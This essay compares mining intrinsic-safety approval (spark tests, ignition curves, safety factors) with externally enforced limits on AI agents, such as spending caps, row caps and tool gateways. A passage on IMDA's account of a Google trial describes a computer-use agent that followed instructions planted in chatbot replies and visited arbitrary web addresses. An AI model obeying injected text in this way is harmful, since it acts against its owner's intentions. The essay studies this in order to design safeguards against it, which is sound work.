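# Intrinsic safety approval as a model for limiting what AI agents can do

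## What intrinsic safety approval is, and what an AI agent is

Intrinsic safety is a method of protecting electrical equipment used where the air may be explosive, such as in a coal mine that gives off methane. The designer keeps the circuit's electrical and thermal energy too low to ignite the gas, both in normal use and after specified failures. A testing authority then examines the finished design and approves it if the circuit stays within that limit. The authority certifies the maximum energy the circuit can release, and does not monitor or certify how the equipment behaves in use.

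An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, such as database queries or payments. Developers cannot list in advance everything the model will choose to do, so it is hard to approve an agent based on its observed behaviour alone. An alternative, based on the mining precedent, is to set limits that the agent cannot exceed whatever the model chooses, and to approve those limits. Mining engineers and regulators produced the literature on intrinsic safety, while AI researchers and governance bodies produced the literature on agents. The comparison between the two is an argument rather than established doctrine, and it may hold for only some parts of the approval.

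### Gas, dust and a signalling bell

Coal seams release methane, which miners call firedamp. It explodes in air only at concentrations between 5.6 and 14.8 per cent by volume, according to Thornton's *The Limiting Conditions for the Safe Use of Electricity in Coal Mining* (1914). Within that range, a small spark can ignite it. Breaking a direct current of one ampere at 100 volts was enough to ignite an 8 per cent mixture. A gas explosion often leads to coal dust explosions. CEP Magazine describes how the first blast throws settled dust into the air, where it ignites, and the dust explosion then raises more dust to fuel the next.

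On 14 October 1913, an explosion at the Universal Colliery in Senghenydd, South Wales, killed 439 men and boys, and a fall of stone later killed a rescuer. It remains Britain's worst mining disaster. NMRS's *Universal. Senghenydd, Glamorganshire. 14th. October, 1913*, a mining history society's account, describes the signalling sets in the pit. Each had a battery of six to nine dry cells of about 1.5 volts, an electric bell in an engine house, and two bare steel wires running along the roadway. To signal, a man pressed the wires together or bridged them with a knife or a file, and a spark jumped when the contact broke. The bell, whose iron cover was not gas-tight, also sparked repeatedly, because a trembler bell rings by making and breaking its own circuit.

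It is uncertain whether any of those sparks caused the explosion. R. A. S. Redmayne, the Chief Inspector of Mines, who led the inquiry, thought that heavy roof falls had probably released a large volume of gas. He saw only two apparent means of ignition, the signalling apparatus and sparks from the falling rock, and did not settle on one. Evan Williams, an assessor at the inquiry, found the signalling evidence "not quite conclusive", according to The Colliery Guardian (1914). A newspaper report in Dominion (1914) gave a naked light at the lamp station as the likelier source. Later accounts tend to leave out this doubt. Cortem Group's *The history of explosion-proof methods of protection*, a manufacturer's page, gives the bell as the cause. The evidence against bells is stronger for an explosion at Bedwas Colliery in March 1912, which Redmayne thought was beyond reasonable doubt caused by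 sparks from a bell. An inspector had warned mine owners across South Wales about it in August 1912.

The Senghenydd owners had presented evidence that their sparks were too weak to ignite gas. Experimenters could test that claim without knowing what had happened on the day of the explosion. R. V. Wheeler, chief chemist to the Explosions in Mines Committee, tested it with bells from the pit. Thornton reports that one bell ignited a methane mixture at its trembler contact with 4.5 volts and 0.45 amperes, while another needed 7.5 volts and 0.7 amperes.

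The coil in the bell explains why such low voltages were dangerous. A coil carrying a current stores energy in its magnetic field, and when the circuit breaks, that energy feeds the spark. The stored energy is ½LI², where L is the coil's inductance and I is the current. Thornton found that the energy in the circuit that just caused ignition was the same for every inductance from 0.02 to 0.6 henry, so a coil with four times the inductance ignites gas at half the current. Wheeler's two bells fit this rather well. Their inductances were 0.34 and 0.13 henry, and by this formula their coils stored about 34 and 32 thousandths of a joule at the point of ignition. Some of that energy may not reach the gas, so these figures don't measure the smallest spark that ignites methane.

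British rules at the time limited signalling circuits to 25 volts but set no condition on the power source. The first of Wheeler's bells ignited gas at less than a fifth of that voltage. The voltage limit did not by itself limit the energy of the spark.

The danger of ignition at the signal wires took longer to establish. Wheeler's first tests produced no ignition there, even at 26 volts and 1.05 amperes. Watts (1914), in *Investigations into a System of Electric Bell Signalling for Use in Collieries*, did get an explosion at the wires, using nine cells and about 8 per cent methane in a wooden gas chamber at a colliery company's laboratory. The official position had shifted by the time Wheeler and Thornton wrote a joint report for the Home Office. The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916) records that an earlier report in the series had found that the flash at bare wires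 could ignite gas in most cases.

Watts also compared two ways of making the bell itself safe, using coke-oven gas, which ignites more easily than methane. One was to enclose the bell in a gas-tight iron case. The other was to fit an ordinary bell with a condenser (a capacitor) across the spark gap to absorb the coil's energy. The ordinary bell had exploded the mixture with four cells, but with the condenser fitted it could not do so even with twelve. Watts preferred the condenser, partly because removing the gas-tight bell's cover immediately destroyed its protection, while he thought no tampering would defeat the condenser. He overstated this advantage, since someone could disconnect the condenser too, but he was already comparing making the spark harmless with enclosing it.

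In his next experiment, he put a condenser across the signal wires and found that ten cells could not ignite the gas when one galvanised wire touched another. Then he soldered a piece of steel file to one wire, to copy what miners did underground, and three cells ignited the gas. He judged the arrangement useless, but he would have passed this dangerous circuit if he had tested only the clean wires.

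Hutcheon (1982), in *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)*, traces intrinsic safety to this work on English mine signalling after the 1913 disaster. The first certificate for equipment above ground followed in 1936, and the first formal standard, which Cortem Group identifies as BS 1259, came in 1945. Intrinsic safety was not widely used until the 1960s.

### What the approval certifies

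In the United States, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) approves electrical equipment for gassy mines. Its regulations (reproduced by FindLaw, 2025) define an intrinsically safe circuit as "incapable of releasing enough electrical or thermal energy under normal or abnormal conditions" to ignite methane or natural gas in its most easily ignitable mixture with air. The definition does not depend on what the equipment is for, so a telephone and a gas detector have to meet the same one.

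The same regulations define the main alternative, an explosion-proof enclosure. This is a box strong enough to withstand methane exploding inside it without serious distortion of its walls, and tight enough at the joints that no flame escapes to ignite the gas outside. The box contains an ignition, whereas an intrinsically safe circuit never has enough energy to start one. A powerful motor needs more energy than intrinsic safety allows, but it can run inside an explosion-proof box.

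Intrinsic safety approval relies heavily on design, but it also involves testing. MSHA's guide for applicants (2015) asks for a finished design, complete drawings, samples and an explanation of the circuit that helps the investigator work out the worst voltages and currents under fault. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) provides for tests that make and break the circuit in the most easily ignitable gas mixture, under conditions chosen to simulate the most hazardous probable faults. A direct-current battery circuit has to produce at least 1,000 sparks in each test, and it passes if nothing ignites. In MSHA's *Spark Ignition Test* (2016), the tester inserts the sparking apparatus where a break, a short circuit or an earth fault could occur in the hazardous area. eCFR's *Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2026) shows that the section on these tests was still in the regulations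 in July 2026, along with a newer subpart that accepts consensus standards.

In these tests, the tester forces the circuit into a bad state and checks whether the energy limit still holds. The tests don't measure how often the circuit would get into that state in service, or how well it does its job the rest of the time.

The rules for methane monitors, the instruments that warn miners of gas, treat intrinsic safety separately from whether the device does its job. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines a monitor's "normal operation" as performing the functions for which it was designed and which MSHA tested, and it defines intrinsic safety in a separate entry. According to FindLaw's *Test for intrinsic safety* (2025), the tester runs a sparking device in the monitor's circuit at least 100 times, at 125 per cent of normal voltage, in flammable gas. A monitor could pass this test and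 still report dangerous air as safe, which would endanger the miners who relied on it. The general rules for mine equipment make the same distinction, with MSHA reserving the right to run "adequacy tests" of whether equipment suits its intended service.

A behavioural test, by contrast, runs a system on sample situations and records what it does, so the result is useful only to the extent that the samples resemble real use. A test of a limit is finite too, and a thousand sparks without an explosion do not strictly prove that a circuit is "incapable" of causing one. Its advantage is that the tester knows which conditions are worse. More voltage, more inductance and a more ignitable mixture all make ignition more likely, so the tester can go to the bad end of the range and beyond it, but still has to think of the file.

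### What an AI agent is

A convenient source for the AI terms is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. Most current agents are built around a language model, which works from written instructions and usually some stored memory.

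Tools let the model act on things outside itself, such as by writing to a file, changing a database, controlling a device or making a payment. The tools an agent may use, and its permissions on each, determine its *action space*, the range of actions open to it. An agent with a read-only connection to a customer database can look up an address but not change it. At the other extreme, computer-use agents have a whole computer with a browser as their main tool, so they can do nearly anything a person could do by clicking and typing.

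*Autonomy* is an agent's freedom to decide how to pursue its goal. It depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how often a person has to approve a step. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from action space by comparing two versions of a software engineering agent. The first has more autonomy but a smaller action space. It can search and read any file on its own initiative to diagnose a fault, but it cannot change files or reach outside systems. The second can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step or a fixed procedure must govern it.

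Agents also read text from sources their owners do not control, which exposes them to *prompt injection*, where someone plants instructions in that text and the agent follows them. IMDA summarises a trial of computer-use agents that Google ran with Singapore government bodies. One agent's job was to test other companies' chatbots, and the testers considered what would happen if an attacker built a chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. In some runs the agent followed instructions in the text to visit arbitrary web addresses, even though its owner's intentions and its tools had not changed.

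IMDA recommends both kinds of test for agents. Behavioural tests check, for example, whether the agent completes its task, follows the procedure and calls the right tool with the right input. Testers should repeat these runs, since an agent may act differently on the same input. In separate advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions stop them. This is much closer to the spark test, because the tester does not have to wait for the model to attempt a forbidden action.

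Some real tests fall between the two. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether employees could use an agent belonging to the property company City Developments Limited to get data they had no right to see. Its testers logged in under restricted accounts and asked about the off-limits subjects indirectly, over several turns of conversation. They were testing a limit, but through the agent's replies, so what they could show depended on the questions they thought to ask.

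### Two meanings of "capability limit"

The word "capability" is ambiguous. IMDA gives "authority, capabilities" as other names for the action space, so an agent without a payment tool lacks the capability to pay. AI researchers more often use the word for what a model is able to do, such as write working software or find a security flaw. A limit on capability can therefore mean either a less able model or an able model with fewer actions available to it.

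An agent's access is separate from its model's capability. A mediocre model can delete a database if it has an administrator's password, but even a brilliant one cannot do so through a read-only connection. Limits on capability and limits on access also require different evidence. An evaluator has to ask a model to attempt a task to show that it is unable to do it, and a failure may mean only that the evaluator asked badly. An engineer can show that an agent has no write access by inspecting its permissions and attempting a write.

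Intrinsic safety resembles the second kind of limit more than the first. Under US rules, a mains supply with ample energy to ignite gas can feed an intrinsically safe circuit, provided that there are energy-limiting components between the two and an explosion-proof enclosure houses the supply side.

The comparison works, though, only if "not permitted" means that something outside the model stops the action. An instruction to leave the payment system alone also limits the agent's permission in the everyday sense, but a planted instruction may override it. IMDA advises organisations to prefer access controls that prevent the call altogether. The remedies suggested in the Google trial included a list of approved websites and better-worded prompts. If software outside the model enforces the list, it works whichever text the model follows, while a better-worded prompt works only if the model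 follows it.

Most of what an organisation wants an agent to do still falls within its permissions, where the model's choices matter a great deal. How far can an assessor base approval on what the agent cannot do, without trusting what it will choose to do?

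## How the ignition limit is measured and what margin is added

An assessor of mining equipment can approve a circuit based on what it cannot do, because experimenters have measured what it takes to ignite the gas. The measurement is less exact than the word "limit" suggests, so the assessor adds a margin.

### The smallest spark that ignites methane

The *minimum ignition energy* of a gas is the smallest spark energy that ignites its most easily ignited mixture with air under set test conditions. For methane, MSHA's *Criteria for the Evaluation and Test of Intrinsically Safe Apparatus* (2008) uses 0.3 millijoules (thousandths of a joule), a figure from Ernest Magison's handbook *Electrical Instruments in Hazardous Locations*.

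A circuit can store energy for a spark in a coil or in a capacitor. The energy in a coil is E = ½LI², as in the colliery bells. A capacitor stores charge and releases it when contacts close. Its energy is E = ½CV², where C is the capacitance in farads and V is the voltage across it. If the energy in a simple coil or capacitor circuit stays below 0.3 millijoules in the worst case, MSHA accepts the circuit without a spark test. At 10 volts, the largest capacitor that meets this rule is

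C = 2E/V² = 2 × 0.0003 / 10² = 0.000006 farads,

or 6 microfarads. By the same reasoning, a coil of 0.1 henry could carry about 77 milliamperes.

The rule doesn't help with a circuit that has only resistance, because such a circuit stores no energy. The spark draws its energy from the supply while the contact opens, so the amount of energy depends on how long the spark lasts.

Sparks in real equipment often need far more than 0.3 millijoules to ignite gas. Wheeler's two colliery bells stored over 30 millijoules, about a hundred times as much, when they ignited gas. A bell's iron core and heavy contacts probably waste more of the coil's energy than a laboratory spark gap does.

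### What an ignition curve plots

An ignition curve shows the circuit values at which sparks begin to ignite a given gas mixture. It plots voltage against capacitance for capacitors, and current against inductance for coils. Each point comes from experiments with real sparks, so the curve reflects the energy lost on the way to the gas, which the simple formulas leave out.

To use a curve, the assessor works out the worst voltage and current the circuit could reach, applies the safety factor, and compares the result with the curve. MSHA accepts the circuit without testing if the result is no more than 90 per cent of the curve's value. If the result is between 90 and 100 per cent, the circuit goes to the spark test. At 100 per cent or above, it fails without being tested.

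The curves allow much more stored energy than the 0.3 millijoule rule does. On the capacitor curve for methane, Calder, Snyder and Burr (2017), in *An Evaluation of the Relative Safety of U.S. Mining Explosion-Protected Equipment*, read a limit of between 80 and 110 microfarads at 15 volts, and between 1,000 and 2,000 microfarads at 12.25 volts.

These readings do not fit a single ignition energy. A 100-microfarad capacitor at 15 volts stores about 11 millijoules, while a 1,500-microfarad capacitor at 12.25 volts stores about 113 millijoules. Both would far exceed the limit under the simple rule.

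*Numerical investigation of transient, low-power metal vapour discharges* (Shekhar, Gortschakow and colleagues, 2018) suggests a partial explanation for the capacitor curve. The paper examines the small arc that forms when a tungsten wire slides off the edge of a cadmium block. The arc typically grew to about 0.3 millimetres and needed at least 10 volts to exist. In the paper's model, the energy associated with those first 10 volts heats the cadmium surface, and only the energy from any voltage above that heats the gas. A 12-volt source would then have little energy left to heat the gas, however large the capacitor. The explanation is only partial because the paper covers opening contacts, whereas a capacitor discharges as contacts close.

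### The spark test

Assessors need the spark test for circuits close to the line and for those the curves do not fit, such as power supplies that limit their current electronically and circuits that combine coils with capacitors. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes worldwide electrical standards, specifies the apparatus. In a gas-filled chamber, a rotating holder usually drags four tungsten wires, each 0.2 millimetres thick, across a rotating cadmium disc, so that each wire repeatedly makes and breaks the circuit.

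In the procedure that MSHA set out in 2016, the test goes as follows:

1. The tester passes a mixture of 8.3 per cent methane in air through the chamber and sets the wire holder turning at 80 revolutions a minute.
2. The tester connects a calibration circuit, which has to ignite the gas within 400 revolutions, or five minutes. If it doesn't, the tester looks for a cause, such as worn wires or a gas leak, and calibrates again.
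3. The tester swaps in the circuit under test, set to its worst condition with any safety factor applied, and runs it for 1,000 revolutions, reversing the polarity after 500. Any ignition is a failure.
4. If nothing has ignited, the tester repeats the calibration, starting within 15 minutes. Should the calibration circuit now fail to ignite the gas within 400 revolutions, the test is invalid.

The second calibration is needed because a test without an explosion could mean either that the circuit is harmless or that the apparatus has stopped working properly. An ignition is not ambiguous in this way, so it counts as a failure with or without a calibration.

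For circuits with a significant coil, the calibration circuit has a 24-volt supply, a 0.1-henry coil and a current of 106 milliamperes. The coil stores about 0.56 millijoules, not quite twice the minimum ignition energy. For circuits without a significant coil, the calibration current at the same voltage is 1.45 amperes, nearly fourteen times as much, which roughly indicates how much a coil adds to the danger.

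The metal of the contacts also affects ignition, as Watts's steel file showed, and cadmium makes ignition easier. MSHA tests some high-voltage or high-frequency circuits a second time with copper wires and a copper disc, for which the calibration currents are higher, at 160 milliamperes and 3.6 amperes. In accident investigations, the tester uses a brass disc and adds no safety factor, presumably because the aim is to establish what the circuit could have done at the time of the accident.

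The tester also has to keep the circuit at full strength throughout the test. Batteries run down and components heat up over more than twelve minutes, so the tester measures the current at least every 500 revolutions and, if it has dropped, replaces or cools parts. The tester removes or bypasses fuses and circuit breakers because MSHA does not rely on them to prevent a spark ignition.

### Two safety factors

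A circuit that passed at its working voltage might still be very close to igniting the gas. MSHA therefore requires a safety factor of 1.5 on energy. Stored energy rises with the square of voltage or current, so the tester multiplies one of them by the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. A lantern battery that gives 14 volts at full charge would be tested at 17.1 volts.

The international standard, IEC 60079-11, applies the factor of 1.5 to the voltage or current, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.25 on energy, as Calder and colleagues explain. Under this standard, the same battery would count as 21 volts. Both sets of rules apply their factor to circuits with one fault or none, and neither adds a margin for circuits with two. American standards outside mining also used to have the lower factor. When the international committee settled the question, the American experts argued that the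 method was already very conservative, but they could not persuade the committee.

The difference between 1.5 and 2.25 has a very large effect on a 10-volt circuit, the example Calder and colleagues chose. Ten volts is about the voltage of a handheld radio.

| Rule | Voltage used for the check | Capacitance allowed at 10 volts | Energy stored at 10 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 millijoules | 10 V | 6 µF | 0.3 mJ |
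| Curve, with 1.5 on voltage (international) | 15 V | about 100 µF | about 5 mJ |
| Curve, with 1.5 on energy (US mines) | 12.25 V | about 1,500 µF | about 75 mJ |

At these voltages, the US factor allows about fifteen times as much capacitance as the international one, because the ignition curve is so steep. If a fixed amount of stored energy caused ignition, it would allow only 1.5 times as much. A designer therefore cannot tell from a safety factor on energy how much larger a component could be before it became dangerous.

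The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because it leaves out MSHA's requirement to stay within 90 per cent of the curve. Including that requirement gives a capacitor circuit accepted on paper a margin of about 1.36 on voltage, or 1.85 on energy. A circuit that is spark tested needs a margin of only 1.5 on energy.

The margin also has to be present where the spark occurs. MSHA gives the example of a solenoid coil protected by 13-volt zener diodes, components that stop the voltage across them from rising past a set value. If the tester turns the supply up to 16 volts, the diodes hold the coil at 13, and the spark is no stronger than before. The tester has to fit 16-volt diodes, then measure the voltage and current at the terminals of the spark apparatus to confirm that both have risen.

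### How much depends on chance

Near the limit, the same circuit may ignite the gas on one contact and not on the next hundred. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute, determines ignition curves with the spark apparatus. According to PTB's *Inherently safe despite higher pressure* (2002), the curves mark an ignition probability of one in a thousand, so a circuit on a curve can still ignite the gas.

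Suppose this probability of 0.001 applies to each contact, and each of the four wires makes one contact per revolution. A full test then has 4,000 contacts. The chance that a circuit on the curve completes the test without an ignition is 0.999^4,000, or about 2 per cent. A circuit with a tenth of that ignition probability would pass about two times in three. On these assumptions, a pass gives 95 per cent confidence only that the circuit ignites the gas less than about once in 1,300 contacts.

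The test is useful even though one explosion in 1,300 sparks would be unacceptable in a telephone. The real circuit has less energy than the test circuit, its contacts are cleaner, and there may be no gas around it.

This calculation also assumes that one laboratory's apparatus is as sensitive as another's. PTB organised a comparison to check this. *Program "Spark Ignition" 2010* describes how a sealed box containing twelve circuits and their power supply went to each laboratory for the same tests. *Einführung des internationalen „PTB Ex Proficiency Testing Scheme“ für Vergleiche zwischen Ex-Laboratorien* (Klausmeyer, Wu and colleagues, 2013) reports the results from 32 laboratories. The testers did not know the circuits' properties. They used 21 per cent hydrogen in air and counted the contacts until the gas ignited, doing this twenty times for each circuit.

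For one of the circuits, the highest laboratory average for the number of contacts needed to get an ignition was 210 per cent above the reference value, the mean of all the laboratories' results. The largest deviation across all twelve circuits was 495 per cent, which means that laboratory needed nearly six times as many contacts as the average.

Some scatter is inevitable. If every contact has the same small chance of igniting the gas, the standard deviation of the number of contacts before ignition is about as large as the mean, and Klausmeyer and colleagues did find a ratio of around one. Averaging twenty counts should reduce the standard deviation to about 22 per cent of the mean. Chance could therefore explain a laboratory being 40 per cent out, but hardly 495 per cent, so the apparatus or its use must have differed.

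A high count is more worrying than a low one, because it means the apparatus ignites the gas less readily. The circuit on the curve, which had a 2 per cent chance of passing, would pass about half the time on an apparatus with a sixth of the normal sensitivity. The comparison used hydrogen, so the figure for methane might differ.

Calibration does not always catch an insensitive apparatus. *Recommendations for performing spark ignition tests with spark test apparatus (STA)* (2013) was published by IECEx, the international certification scheme for this equipment, as a result of the PTB comparison. It warns that an apparatus left unused for a month or so can change in sensitivity. It recommends running such an apparatus in air for about four hours, even if it has just passed calibration. It also warns that a temperature limiter may switch a circuit off partway through the test, so a tester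 who was not monitoring the output would record a pass for a circuit that was no longer live.

IECEx expects wide scatter because of the design of the apparatus, and the problem persists. *On energy discharge profile in spark test apparatus* (2025), from a Romanian mine safety institute and the University of Petrosani, cites a laboratory comparison with deviations from −100 to 400 per cent. In the paper's own measurements, spark energy varied unevenly and clustered around several values.

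The ignition limit could instead be calculated from physics. Shekhar and colleagues, some of whom work at PTB, describe the experimental methods as unreliable and want to replace them with something that has a sounder scientific basis. Their model predicted the arc's voltage and current well. They then tried a standard simplification, which treats the arc as having a single temperature at each point, but the calculated electrical resistance was badly wrong. A full calculation would need much more difficult physics.

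### The supplies that failed a retest

On 23 December 1998, the Londonderry testing laboratory in New South Wales retested two certified power supply models made by Austdac, both with a rated output of 24 volts and 1 ampere. NSW Resources' *Intrinsically safe power supplies* (1998), the safety alert issued that day, states that gas ignited at a current "significantly lower than 1 ampere". The alert required every coal mine to take both models out of service immediately.

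Londonderry had itself certified the first supplies in the range in 1995. *When IS is not safe*, a trade report on the affair in International Coal News, found that apparently nobody had spark-tested the failed supplies before. The Australian standard allowed either a check on paper against the ignition curves or a physical test. The curves do not fit supplies like these, which limited their current with electronics instead of a resistor. The standard contained a warning about this, which International Coal News quotes from a government circular.

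Bell and Hookham's *Mines count costs of IS power supply bungle* reports that the withdrawal affected more than 50 mines in New South Wales and Queensland. Many used the power supplies to control the powered roof supports at the coal face. The Dartbrook mine lost about a day and a half of full production and then ran slowly for about five weeks. Queensland let its mines keep the supplies if they could show that workers were not at risk. The manager of one New South Wales mine preferred that approach because the supplies had worked without incident and his mine had never had any gas. The state's assistant director of safety operations replied that he had a legal duty to remove equipment that did not comply.

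In February 1999, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Intrinsically safe power supplies* told mines to review all their installed intrinsically safe circuits and to check with manufacturers that the values on the approval documents would pass a spark test. Austdac modified its 12-volt supply and, according to International Coal News, cut its rated current to 1.65 amperes.

The failure led to years of research into a better test. In *Electronic spark tester available for testing*, the Australian research organisation Mining3 describes a device it developed with PTB. The device electronically imitates the opening of a contact and records how the power supply responds, without any gas or real sparks. It gives a graded result, so a designer can see how close a supply came to failing.

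Mining3's *Electronic spark tester* cites two such retest failures, which forced approved products out of service, as evidence that the existing spark apparatus is unreliable. The 1998 case only weakly supports this because, if the trade report is right, the error was in the paper assessment and the spark test exposed it. But Londonderry said the apparatus can give inconsistent results with supplies of this type, so a single pass in 1995 might not have been conclusive either.

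### Criteria whose basis is lost

Some numbers in the approval rules never had firm experimental support, and the evidence for others has disappeared. NIOSH encountered this problem when it asked whether US mines could safely accept equipment approved to the international standard. A detailed comparison, summarised by Calder and colleagues, covered more than 360 sections of the US mine criteria. The US rules appeared stricter in 66 sections and less strict in 44. The 66 sections fell into 28 technical categories, and for 11 of those the researchers could not establish what the difference meant for safety.

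After discussions with MSHA, they looked for conclusive evidence that the international rules protected miners at least as well. Most of the criteria were forty to fifty years old. Many of the people who wrote them had died or retired, and nobody had been required to keep the supporting data.

Calder and colleagues could trace the rule for fuses. A fuse rated at 1 ampere can carry more than 1 ampere for some time before it melts, so an assessor has to decide how much current might heat the components behind it. Under the international standard, the assessor assumes 1.7 times the fuse's rating. British engineers had run several test programmes more than fifty years earlier, but the results varied too much to support a sound conclusion, so the fuse experts settled on 1.7 as a reasonable compromise. US mine assessors instead use the current that opens the fuse within two minutes, which is always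 higher. Calder and colleagues doubt that new tests would resolve the difference, because the tests would need thousands of fuses and might be just as inconclusive.

The search did find solid evidence for the international standard's rule that small electronic components may run hotter than larger ones. Test data from England and Germany showed that small parts and fine wires could get considerably hotter than a gas's usual ignition temperature without igniting it. The US criteria were therefore stricter than they needed to be.

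Calder and colleagues concluded that the two sets of rules give equivalent protection for portable equipment. They relied heavily on the larger international safety factor to offset weaknesses elsewhere in the international rules. This is reasonable where the weakness concerns spark energy, but less convincing for a fuse rule that concerns heat, because the extra margin on sparks does not lower a component's temperature.

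### Why engineers trust the method

Klausmeyer and colleagues did not judge the test unsafe despite the wide scatter between laboratories, because it combines many worst-case conditions that would not all occur together in practice. The gas mixture is close to ideal for ignition, the metal is a sensitive one, and the circuit is at its worst setting for thousands of contacts in a row. They were more concerned about unfair competition, since a manufacturer could gain or lose a certificate depending on which laboratory it went to.

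Calder and colleagues add that equipment built to the international standard has run safely for millions of hours, often around gases that ignite more easily than methane, and that experts from many countries have reviewed the rules repeatedly. The service record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that every certified device is within the limit, because a device can exceed the limit for years without harm if no flammable gas is present when it sparks. The Australian supplies also had a clean record until they were tested in the spark apparatus.

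A stronger reason for trust is that an assessor who knows which direction is safer can compensate for a rough measurement or a lost record by staying further below the limit. At 15 volts the capacitor limit might be 80 or 110 microfarads, but 50 is safer than either. This works only if the limit applies to the kind of circuit being assessed, as the Australian case showed. To add a safety factor to the limits on an AI agent, an assessor would first need a quantity for which less is reliably safer.

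## What a limit on an AI agent could be measured in

An energy limit works because one measurable quantity separates harmless sparks from dangerous ones. Engineers have found quantities that serve a similar purpose for robots that work beside people, and regulators have found one for software that trades shares. These robots and trading programs are more like AI agents than a mine telephone is, because they may do many different things in a day and the limit has to hold for all of them.

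### Robots that touch people

Most industrial robots work behind fences, because an arm strong enough to lift a car door can crush a person. Some lighter arms share their workspace with people. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published contact limits for these arms in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In 2025, it moved the limits into its main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2.

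The specification gives both a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body, because the same force hurts more through a sharp corner than through a padded surface. The pressure values come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Pain generally starts before injury, so a limit set at the onset of pain includes some safety margin.

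For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, if the robot traps the person against something. It is twice that for a brief knock from which the person can recoil. A designer still has to turn the force into a speed. The specification treats the body region as a spring, so the energy it absorbs by the time the force reaches F is

E = F²/2k,

where k is the stiffness of the region. With a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest, 280 newtons corresponds to about 1.6 joules. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass could hit a 40-kilogram torso at about 0.63 metres per second without exceeding that, and an arm with 20 kilograms at about 0.48. As with an ignition curve, the designer can get from a measured harm to a property of the machine without knowing what job the robot will do.

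The limit covers only harm from contact. An arm carrying a knife or an open pan of acid can injure someone at much lower forces, so the installer has to assess the tool and the load separately.

### Trading limits and Knight Capital

Automated trading is closer still to an AI agent, because the software decides what to do and acts by sending messages. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. A broker must have controls that block an order before it is sent if it would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must keep them under its direct and exclusive control, so that customers can't loosen them.

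The rule contains no figure. Each broker decides how much it can afford to lose, which is a business decision, whereas the ignition energy of methane is measured. A broker can set such a limit because dollar amounts can be added together whatever strategy produced the orders. An order's dollar value is still an imperfect measure of the possible loss, since a share bought for 20 dollars can lose at most 20 dollars, but a share sold short can lose more than its price.

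On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function, and on the eighth server the flag still switched it on. The old function kept sending orders because it no longer detected when the original order had been filled. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

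The average trade was for roughly 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let most of the orders through. A limit on the total position could have stopped them, and Knight had set one of 2 million dollars on the account that collected the unwanted positions. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order, and the account ended up with positions worth billions. Knight relied on staff to watch a monitoring tool that displayed positions after the trades had happened.

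The staff did not make up for the missing control. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. Later, engineers trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

### What software can count

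The obvious place to limit an agent is the tool call. A *gateway*, which is ordinary software outside the model, can check each call and block those not permitted. The gateway has to be able to read the quantity being limited before the action happens and add it up over many actions. A smaller amount also has to be reliably safer, as it is with spark energy.

Money meets these conditions best. A payment call contains an amount, which the gateway can compare with a cap and add to a running total. IMDA describes agents that need a person's approval for payments above a set amount. That threshold is weak by itself, since an agent can split a $400 payment into eight payments of $50. A daily limit on total spending fixes this if it covers every tool that gives away value. Otherwise, an agent that had reached its refund limit could start issuing vouchers. A spending limit also misses commitments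 that require no immediate payment, such as accepting a two-year contract.

Changed records are almost as easy to count, because a database can report how many rows a command alters before making the change permanent. But rows differ from one another far more than dollars do. Correcting the spelling of 1,000 street names does little harm, while changing one row could replace a supplier's bank account number or make an ordinary user an administrator. A cap on rows is still useful against mass deletion, and a firm can set stricter caps for sensitive tables, though someone has to identify them. Reading needs a cap too, even for a read-only agent, because nobody can take back a leaked customer list.

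A cap on how fast an agent can act limits the damage only if the size of each action and the time until someone steps in are also limited. Knight made nearly 90,000 trades a minute. If software had held it to 1,000 a minute, and the loss had scaled with the number of trades, Knight would have lost about 5 million dollars in the same 45 minutes. A large broker could hardly have done its normal business under that cap, but a small shop's customer service agent could probably work under a much lower one.

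Reversibility has no natural unit, so people have to judge it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) grades tools as low, medium or high risk based partly on reversibility. Its two annotators disagreed on some tools, including one for updating calendar events, because moving an event could move a legal deadline. They resolved such cases by choosing the higher grade.

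An assessor could instead measure reversibility as a length of time. Suppose a bank can recall a payment within 24 hours. A firm that checks its payments every 12 hours can undo a bad one, but a firm that checks every two days will find many of them too late to recall. The measurement therefore depends on how often the firm checks as well as on the tool.

Whether an agent can reach outside systems affects whether a firm can count the other quantities at all. IMDA distinguishes tools confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment that cannot affect other systems), tools that reach an organisation's internal systems, and tools that reach external ones. A firm can log every change to its own systems and can often restore a backup. If an agent posts data to another company's server, the firm can count the bytes sent but cannot measure what happens to them afterwards.

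### A refund agent with a ceiling

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of at most 50 dollars each, and at most 200 of them a day. Staff would notice a fault after two days. The most the shop can lose is

50 × 200 × 2 = 20,000 dollars.

This figure is the same whether the cause is a software bug, a lying customer or a prompt injection. The assessor does not have to predict what the model will do, so the refund limit serves roughly the same purpose as the energy limit on a circuit.

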